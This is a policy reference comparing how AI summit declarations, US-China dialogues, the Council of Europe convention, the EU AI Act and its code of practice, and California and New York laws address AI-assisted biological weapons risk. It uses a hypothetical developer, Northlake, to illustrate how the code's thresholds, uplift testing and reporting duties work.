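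Other industries set risk thresholds more successfully because they have more data. American aviation regulators, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. Participants at the Paris session pointed out that AI systems change constantly, can do many different things and have a short record of past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair argument for starting early, but the data needed to set thresholds for AI is still missing. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and countries may reasonably differ on that.

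Without an international agreement, individual AI developers have set their own thresholds for biological risk. According to the OECD's summary, their safety frameworks often include capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Soon after Bletchley, Frank predicted that consensus on measures to prevent the development of dangerous biological agents "should be reasonably easy to reach", since all the countries there belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. In fact, Israel attended but was not a party to the convention. More importantly, a government can wholly oppose biological weapons without knowing how much help from an AI model is too much.

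### Who endorsed each text

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration at Bletchley, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministerial statement in Seoul. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the declaration but not the statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined in Seoul. New Zealand also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, bringing its total to 29 countries.

The two texts have similar numbers of signatories, but China endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration, which covers biological risk with the single word "biotechnology". It did not endorse the Seoul statement, which describes the risk. China's absence makes a large difference because, as Frank observed in 2023, most of the companies in control of frontier AI seemed to be based in the United States, the United Kingdom or China. At least one Chinese company did join the separate voluntary commitments that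 16 AI firms made in Seoul the day before the ministerial statement.

MLex reported that China attended the ministerial sessions but was not part of the agreements. The British announcement also recorded China's participation in the safety discussions and gave no reason for its absence from the list. Brazil and Ireland may not have sent anyone, since the CSIS analysts note that attendance was lower than at Bletchley. Ireland also had some indirect representation through the EU.

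The lists of signatories don't show that the Seoul statement lost support because it named biological weapons. China and Brazil both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and a Brazilian ambassador chairs the talks on strengthening it. A government might also dislike other passages in the statement, such as the one on promoting outside evaluations of models developed in its territory.

Joining either text required very little. New Zealand's technology minister, Judith Collins, announced her country's decision in a government press statement, *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. Neither text has a ratification procedure that would have required a vote in parliament, and neither sets up a body to ask endorsers what they have done since. None of the 27 countries broke a commitment when the Paris summit ended without a shared threshold, because they had stated only an ambition to develop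 proposals.

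## Paris, New Delhi and the US–China talks

Governments have issued two AI summit texts since the Seoul summit, one in Paris in February 2025 and one in New Delhi a year later, and neither mentions biological weapons. Experts kept working on the subject at side events and in unofficial talks, and organisations from China, Russia and the United States endorsed a fairly detailed set of recommendations. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. Biological weapons may be on its agenda, but the main public evidence is a paraphrased remark by the US Treasury secretary.

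### Paris

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Participants set priorities such as reducing digital divides and avoiding market concentration, and nine countries launched a platform for AI in the public interest. The text contains no biological terms. In the paragraph on trust and safety, the only risk participants promised to keep addressing is to "information integrity", which broadly means the risk from false or misleading content.

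A note at the top of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", though the Canadian government's copy leaves the note out. This limit need not have excluded biological weapons. The note describes it as the approach of earlier summits, and ministers at one of those, in Seoul, had named biological weapons. A person who uses a commercial chatbot to help plan an attack is also misusing a civil product. A government's weapons programme would fall outside a civil-only text, but the Seoul ministers had not covered such programmes either.

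Participants also favoured open AI models, as long as these comply with each country's own rules. Open release is hard to undo, which matters more for a powerful biological design tool than for a translation tool. The statement leaves each country to decide whether biological design tools need different treatment.

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China, Brazil and Ireland signed, although none had endorsed the ministerial statement in Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom had endorsed the Seoul statement but did not sign in Paris.

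A British government spokesperson explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. That complaint could cover biological weapons, though the spokesperson did not mention them. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and included chemical and biological weapons among the risks it would study. The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The two governments therefore had different reasons for not signing, and Britain apparently wanted more about security in the text.

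### New Delhi

The declaration from the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has even less about danger and doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". The word "uplift" is in a sentence about AI's potential to improve life for "all sections of society".

In one short section, "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They did not define security, which could mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting people from what AI systems help others do. Only the second meaning relates to biological weapons. Policy frameworks could include laws, but governments did not call for any in this section.

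The same section recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. A government or company could contribute a test for biological risk, but others could ignore it because the collection and its guidance note are voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is only a few pages long.

In the New Delhi text's section on science, governments recognised that removing barriers to AI research infrastructure, and making more of it available, can promote the use of AI in research across countries. This resembles the duty to share biology for peaceful purposes in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention also bans helping others make biological weapons, and the New Delhi text has no equivalent ban.

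The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the declaration. Its security section matches the final one word for word, and the differences elsewhere are trivial, such as corrected grammar and a blank for the number of countries. Nobody, therefore, removed a reference to biology in the last nine days. But the Council describes the draft as "revised" on its cover page, so there was at least one earlier version, and negotiators could have added and dropped such a reference before 10 February.

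Eighty-seven countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The EU and a UN agricultural fund also endorsed it.

The four summit texts so far compare as follows:

| Text | Reference to biological risk | Countries | US | UK | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Biotechnology", once | 28, later 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
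| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Biological weapons, with a described capability | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | 58 | No | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China have endorsed, and together they contain a single word on biological risk. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement even though it left biology out, so naming biological weapons may not be what keeps countries from signing.

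### What experts agreed on the side

Biological risk came up in Paris at an official side event. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biosecurity, held the event with RAND for policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity specialists and experts from several AI safety institutes. According to NTI (2025), one goal was a shared framework for deciding which thresholds in AI development present unacceptable biological risks.

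The participants did not produce such a framework. They stressed that technical experts needed to agree on red lines for biological capabilities, which policymakers would then have to support. Nine months earlier, the ministers in Seoul had planned to work with experts on agreeing such red lines, but in Paris the experts were still discussing how to begin. The safety institute experts did agree that working with outside specialists would help them develop a research agenda on technical safeguards.

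NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, a group of experts on AI and biology, has continued this work. In NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*, more than 35 specialists called on governments, companies, scientists and funders to take urgent measures to prevent misuse while protecting beneficial research.

The most detailed recommendations came from a dialogue, mainly about military AI, between American, Chinese and other experts. INHR, an organisation based in Geneva and the United States, runs it with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, whose members later met in Geneva, Shanghai and online. The resulting document, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), contains 20 recommendations. Its preamble warns that AI could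 make it much easier to design, acquire and use biological weapons.

The recommendations cover both general-purpose models and biological design tools, so they avoid the uncertainty about narrow AI in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. They concentrate on harms that could affect the whole world. Among other things, INHR recommends that governments:

- require regular safety evaluations for the most dangerous biological capabilities
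- build their own teams to probe models for such capabilities, using safe substitutes where a real experiment could create something dangerous
- test combinations of models, robots and other tools as well as single models
- consider limits on open access to some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data
- set screening policies for synthetic DNA and RNA, covering manufacturers, users and makers of desktop synthesis machines
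- name an official contact point for other governments on AI and biology

Testing language models together with specialised design tools is a useful addition, because a model might do poorly on a biological design task by itself and much better once it can operate such a tool. A government that tested the two separately could miss the risk.

INHR's recommendations are less ambitious than the list suggests. It says governments should "require" regular evaluations, but only "actively consider" appropriate consequences when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. A government could follow that advice by passing a law that makes companies test their models but lets them release any model they have tested. INHR also favours thresholds based on capabilities but doesn't propose one. Still, its recommendations are much closer to a workable policy than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

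Fourteen organisations, including INHR, endorsed the recommendations. The others include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS helped draft the recommendations but, as a matter of policy, does not endorse such documents.

None of these organisations can commit a government, and the working group's members took part as individuals. Still, the endorsements show that institutions in rival countries can accept a text that connects AI with biological weapons and recommends specific measures. Two months earlier, diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention had not managed to mention AI in their draft, but they needed every delegation to agree, whereas INHR needed only the organisations that were willing to sign.

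In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in another unofficial US–China dialogue, on AI and national security. The programme's topics also include the two sides' shared concern about biological and cyber risks.

Leading computer scientists from China and the West have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed a set of red lines, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. This red line is broader than the Seoul ministers' wording two months later because it would also apply to help for a government. But "substantially" is no easier to measure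 than the ministers' "meaningfully".

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The official dialogue began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China confirmed that the two countries would hold talks on governing AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. The Seoul ministers had raised a similar concern about non-state actors.

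Negotiators worked out more of the arrangement on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents.

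Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the plan later that week in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would qualify. The Chinese foreign ministry described much the same outcome but called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue".

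The passages that press reports quote from the two governments' announcements do not mention biology. An AFP article in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, lists people using AI to help build biological weapons among the dangers that concern both countries. But those are the reporter's words, and they do not appear in the government statements the article quotes.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* provides the best evidence that American officials want to discuss biological risk. The Turkish newspaper reported that Bessent said future discussions could cover protocols for critical threats, including the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The article paraphrases him and does not include the date or place of his remarks.

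*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes a similar remark that Bessent made to the television channel CNBC on 21 September. He said he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors". The quotation does not mention biology. He may have mentioned it elsewhere in the interview or on another occasion, or whoever paraphrased him may have added it to explain what "non-state actors" might do. At most, an American official has said that the two countries could discuss biological weapons at some point, and there is no sign that China has agreed to do so.

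#### Whether biology would count as an incident

The communication channel, as specialists describe it, seems poorly suited to biological risk. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks using AI, which could cover a biological attack, but the rest of the discussion was about software and infrastructure.

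Cyber incidents are relatively easy to fit into a notification system because they are observable, but biological misuse may leave nothing to report until very late. For example, a Chinese company might discover that a user in a third country has spent a month asking its model for help with a dangerous pathogen. Since no system has failed and nobody is ill, an official might reasonably decide there has been no incident. The official might decide the same about a laboratory test showing that an unreleased model gives beginners far more help than its predecessor did. In both cases the other government would probably want to know, and a warning would be most useful before anything happened.

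Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. For biology, setting that threshold would mean deciding how much help from a model is too much, a question the Seoul ministers left open.

The dialogue could be more useful than the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American companies already test their models for biological risk, so an honest exchange about testing would probably touch on it even if it were not on the agenda.

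#### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next round of the dialogue was due around then, but press accounts of the leaders' meeting mention no separate session on AI, so it is unclear whether it took place.

Bessent afterwards emphasised a result about armed forces. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

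China's version was more general. Xi told Trump that they should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drug control. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared on 20 November.

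None of these accounts mentions biological weapons, though "security risks" could include them, as could "security" in New Delhi. The understanding on military decisions does little to address biological risk because it concerns what armed forces may let AI do. The biological danger that both governments seem to worry about comes from people outside any army, who would be making the decisions themselves rather than leaving them to AI.

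Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, speaking to VOA, suggested the more modest aim of having each country explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Biological weapons would be a sensible first topic for such talks, because both countries have already renounced them and neither would gain if a terrorist group acquired one.

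### The United Nations

In Paris, participants also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who are supposed to produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without prescribing policy. Governments and other participants can discuss such findings in the dialogue.

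The founding resolution does not single out biological weapons. Either body could still address them, because they fit easily under "risks" and the dialogue's themes include safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But the experts would have to choose to cover the subject, and governments could then decide not to act on their conclusions.

China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this when he welcomed the dialogue with Washington in September. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety at the APEC summit, while Trump opposed global rules. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quoted Trump telling the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist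 regulation" of the technology. If the UN panel did recommend that governments test AI models for biological risk, any attempt to make this an international rule would probably have to proceed without the United States, where many of the most capable models are made.

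## Binding rules in Europe and the EU code of practice

Europe has produced two legally binding texts on AI. The Council of Europe's treaty doesn't mention biology. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but mentions biological risk only in an introductory passage. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet these requirements, and those that sign its safety chapter must assess whether their models could help someone carry out a biological attack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their duties under the Act.

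### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe that helped draft it can also join. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and binds only states that have ratified it. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces a 2025 proposal for the EU itself to join.

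Each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, these include measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks and, "where appropriate", to require testing before a system's first use. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

The convention never mentions biology or weapons. Its preamble encourages governments to consider wider risks, including risks to human health, but a preamble creates no duties. A lawyer could still argue that Article 16 covers biological attacks because they would violate the victims' right to life, which would help a government that wanted to regulate. But a reluctant government could reply that its measures only have to reflect the severity and probability of a harm, and nobody knows how probable an AI-assisted biological attack is.

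The convention's rules on companies are also fairly loose. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other firms, a party only has to "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt.

National security is the largest exception. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside it altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies regardless of who carries out the activity. A government laboratory that tests whether AI models can help with work on pathogens could therefore be exempt, and so could a contractor doing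 the same work. An ordinary company selling a chatbot could not easily claim the exemption. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, which includes the Biological Weapons Convention for its members, so the exemption doesn't permit a biological weapons programme.

Parties to the convention must report on their progress within two years of joining and set up independent oversight at home. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention imposes no fines. EU members apply EU rules among themselves on the matters it covers, and those rules are much more specific about AI models.

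### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies to companies directly, without the need for national laws. Its strictest duties for model developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the definition in its annotated copy of *Article 55*. A systemic risk comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security, among other things. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would fit this description.

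Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 116 days to perform that many. A company can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*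 (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the act in July 2026, but the 10^25 figure is still in the current text.

Training compute is a poor guide to biological risk, although it is convenient because developers can calculate it before testing a model. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could pose different biological risks if one developer left most of virology out of the training data. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, so the Commission must update the threshold when necessary.

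Once a model is in the category, its provider, usually the company that developed it, has four additional duties. *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists adequate cybersecurity as the fourth duty.

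None of the four duties refers to biology. The reference is in recital 110, one of the numbered passages that precede the articles and give the reasons for them. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the recital lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry ...", among those that "international approaches" had identified. It doesn't specify which approaches, but non-binding international work on AI evidently influenced the wording of a binding law.

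A recital can't create a duty by itself, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that authorities and courts interpret the articles in light of the recitals. A company that assessed its model for cyberattacks and ignored biology would struggle to argue that it had covered the systemic risks in Article 55. A company would have a stronger case in a dispute over which biological tests to run, because neither the article nor the recital specifies any.

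### One model under the code of practice

The code of practice is much more precise. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting its safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the final version, published in July 2025. It contains ten commitments, and most of its operative sentences begin with "Signatories will".

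Companies must look for any systemic risks their models might pose, and every assessment must cover four "specified" risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers attacks and accidents. It includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do, at any stage from a weapon's design to its use.

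This definition is broader than the one ministers agreed in Seoul, which covered only help for non-state actors. "Malicious actors" can include governments, and the reference to greater harm covers a model that is useless to beginners but helps an expert do more damage. But "significantly" is as vague as the ministers' "meaningfully". To address this, the code requires each company to define its own measurable levels of risk.

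Suppose an invented company, Northlake, has signed the code and is training a general-purpose model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the presumption, so Northlake notifies the Commission. (Companies unsure how to start can consult METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document that an AI evaluation group wrote for a hypothetical developer, using an earlier draft of the code.)

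#### Setting the limits

Northlake first needs a framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it releases Heron. The framework must divide biological risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. A company may use a different kind of criterion for some other systemic risks, but not for the four specified ones.

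Northlake decides that its second tier starts when a model raises beginners' success at a harmless laboratory task by 10 percentage points over internet search alone. The code doesn't suggest a figure, so another company could choose 25 points if it could justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Northlake must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

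#### Scenarios and tests

The company then writes scenarios of how the risk might become real. In one, a beginner asks Heron why an experiment keeps failing. In another, a group of trained biologists connects Heron to a biological design tool. Under the code, Northlake can choose the number of scenarios and the amount of detail, as long as both are "appropriate".

Northlake collects evidence that doesn't depend on Heron, for example from scientific papers and interviews with experts, and then tests the model itself. The code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, adversarial testing and human uplift studies. Testers must try to bring out Heron's full ability, with at least as much skill as a relevant wrongdoer would have. They also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they would learn little about the model's abilities if it refused every question.

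Outside evaluators must normally run tests as well. Northlake can skip them if Heron is no riskier than a comparable model that already counts as safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Under the code, at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Twenty days would be too short for many laboratory trials, so Northlake started its trial early.

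#### Deciding what the results mean

Of 400 beginners who used internet search alone, 80 completed the task. Of another 400 who also had Heron, 108 did. The uplift is 7 percentage points, below the 10-point line, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 13, so the true uplift could be on either side of the line.

For unclear results like this one, the code requires companies to include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including the chance that their tests underestimated the model or that a safeguard will fail. Northlake's policy is to assume the worst figure in the interval, so it treats Heron as having reached the second tier.

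A less cautious company could use the same data and add a fixed margin of 2 points. Its total would be 9, which would keep its model in the first tier and allow the company to release it without the additional safeguards. Both companies would say their margins were "appropriate". The code requires them to write down their reasoning, which the AI Office can challenge, but doesn't guarantee that they will reach the same answer.

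#### Safeguards

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The hypothetical testing law near the start of this reference had no such condition. Northlake can't release Heron under its framework until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train Heron to refuse certain requests, monitor conversations, or limit some biological functions to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The code also encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

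Northlake must also protect Heron from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. At a minimum, it must plan for attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. These cybersecurity commitments end if Northlake publishes Heron's parameters, the numbers that make the model work, because there is nothing left to steal. Northlake would have to take that into account before publishing them, since the safeguards must suit the way it releases the model.

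#### Reporting to the AI Office

Before releasing Heron, Northlake writes a Model Report in which it describes the evaluations, their results and the safeguards, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. For each relevant evaluation, Northlake includes at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' questions and Heron's responses, so that officials don't have to rely entirely on the company's summary. Northlake can remove material from the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

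Northlake must give the AI Office its report by the time Heron goes on the market. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if officials think Northlake is acting in good faith and the company has supplied an interim version. The code therefore doesn't let the AI Office approve or reject every model in advance. Northlake decides whether to release Heron, and officials may not read the full explanation until people are already using the model.

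The public sees less, because Northlake has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

#### After release

If Heron is among Northlake's most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. It must also reassess Heron before launching a change that would undermine its earlier conclusions. For example, Northlake might have to repeat the full assessment before letting Heron operate a protein design tool.

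Northlake must report a death within 10 days of learning that Heron was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15. These deadlines are of limited use against biological weapons because they apply only after people are ill or dead. If a user asks suspicious questions about a pathogen but nobody is harmed, that is at most what the code calls a near miss, which has no reporting deadline of its own.

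A near miss can still reach the AI Office through Northlake's Model Report. If the near miss seriously weakens Northlake's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the company must revise the report within a reasonable time and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. This process is slower than an incident report, but it appears to offer more than the planned communication channel between Washington and Beijing.

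### Why a voluntary code matters

Signing the code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the safety chapter to meet those obligations. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

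In practice, a company that refuses to sign must design its own way of assessing systemic risk and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. Under the code's objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could complete all the paperwork on biological risk and still break the law if its assessment were careless.

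The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers biological risk. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it thought went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Any company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must comply with Article 55, whether or not it signed the code.

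### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can now request information, demand access to a model for its own evaluations, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

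*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. It must also let the company respond first and take account of any commitments made in a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

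Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. This avoids 27 national interpretations of biological risk, but it also means that one office needs enough biologists and AI specialists to question the largest companies in the field.

No fine or recall under these powers appears to be public. The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a company's methods and ask for improvements. It said before August that these dialogues would continue or intensify, and it reported that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it. The dialogues may well be improving companies' biological testing, but confidentiality rules protect much of the information, so outsiders can't easily tell.

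### Would a small biological design tool be covered?

Suppose a university group trains a model on protein sequences and puts it online for anyone to download. The model can only propose new proteins. Article 55 would apply only if it were a general-purpose model. The definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* requires "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A tool that only designs proteins would almost certainly not meet that definition, even if the proteins were dangerous.

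The Commission's guidelines give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. As the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions summarises them, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. It would be hard to call protein sequences language, even though they are written in letters. Even very large biological models have stayed below the higher threshold for systemic risk. EvolutionaryScale put the training compute of its protein model ESM3 at about 10^24 operations, a tenth of that threshold.

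The Commission couldn't solve this by designating the university's tool as a systemic risk, because it can designate models below the compute threshold only if they are already general-purpose. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act also doesn't cover models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so the tool is excluded while it is still an internal research project.

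The tool could come under the code indirectly. When Northlake assesses Heron, it has to consider other software that people might foreseeably connect to it, and a popular protein design tool would qualify. But the duty would be Northlake's, and Article 55 would not require the university to test its tool or add safeguards. The process also would not cover a biologist who used the tool without Heron. This is a serious gap, because most of the potentially dangerous tools in the survey described earlier were fully open-source.

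### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, includes biological weapons in the text of the law. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU code has no casualty figure, and it also covers models that could significantly lower the barriers for beginners without matching an expert's help.

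California also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the internet-only comparison in an uplift study. It might exclude some of the help models give with planning, which often consists of finding and organising public information.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they choose their own thresholds, as in Europe. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the hundreds of millions of euros some companies could owe in the EU.

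New York's legislature originally set a higher threshold for harm in its RAISE Act, with "critical harm" meaning harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both states regulate only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and about a hundred times what EvolutionaryScale reported for ESM3.

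## The G7 code and the NIST, ISO and Chinese standards

Companies managing AI risk often start from voluntary guidance. Three of the four especially prominent documents name biological weapons: the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The fourth, ISO/IEC 42001, does not name them, but it is the only one that auditors can certify a company against. None of the four specifies how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

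| Document | Words on biology | Who is supposed to act | Test or threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | Organisations developing the most advanced AI | Testing before release, no threshold | Nobody, but companies can publish a report |
| NIST profile, July 2024 | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Suggests both, and leaves the details to the company | Nobody |
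| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | None | Any organisation that builds, provides or uses AI | Neither for biology | Auditors, if the company wants a certificate |
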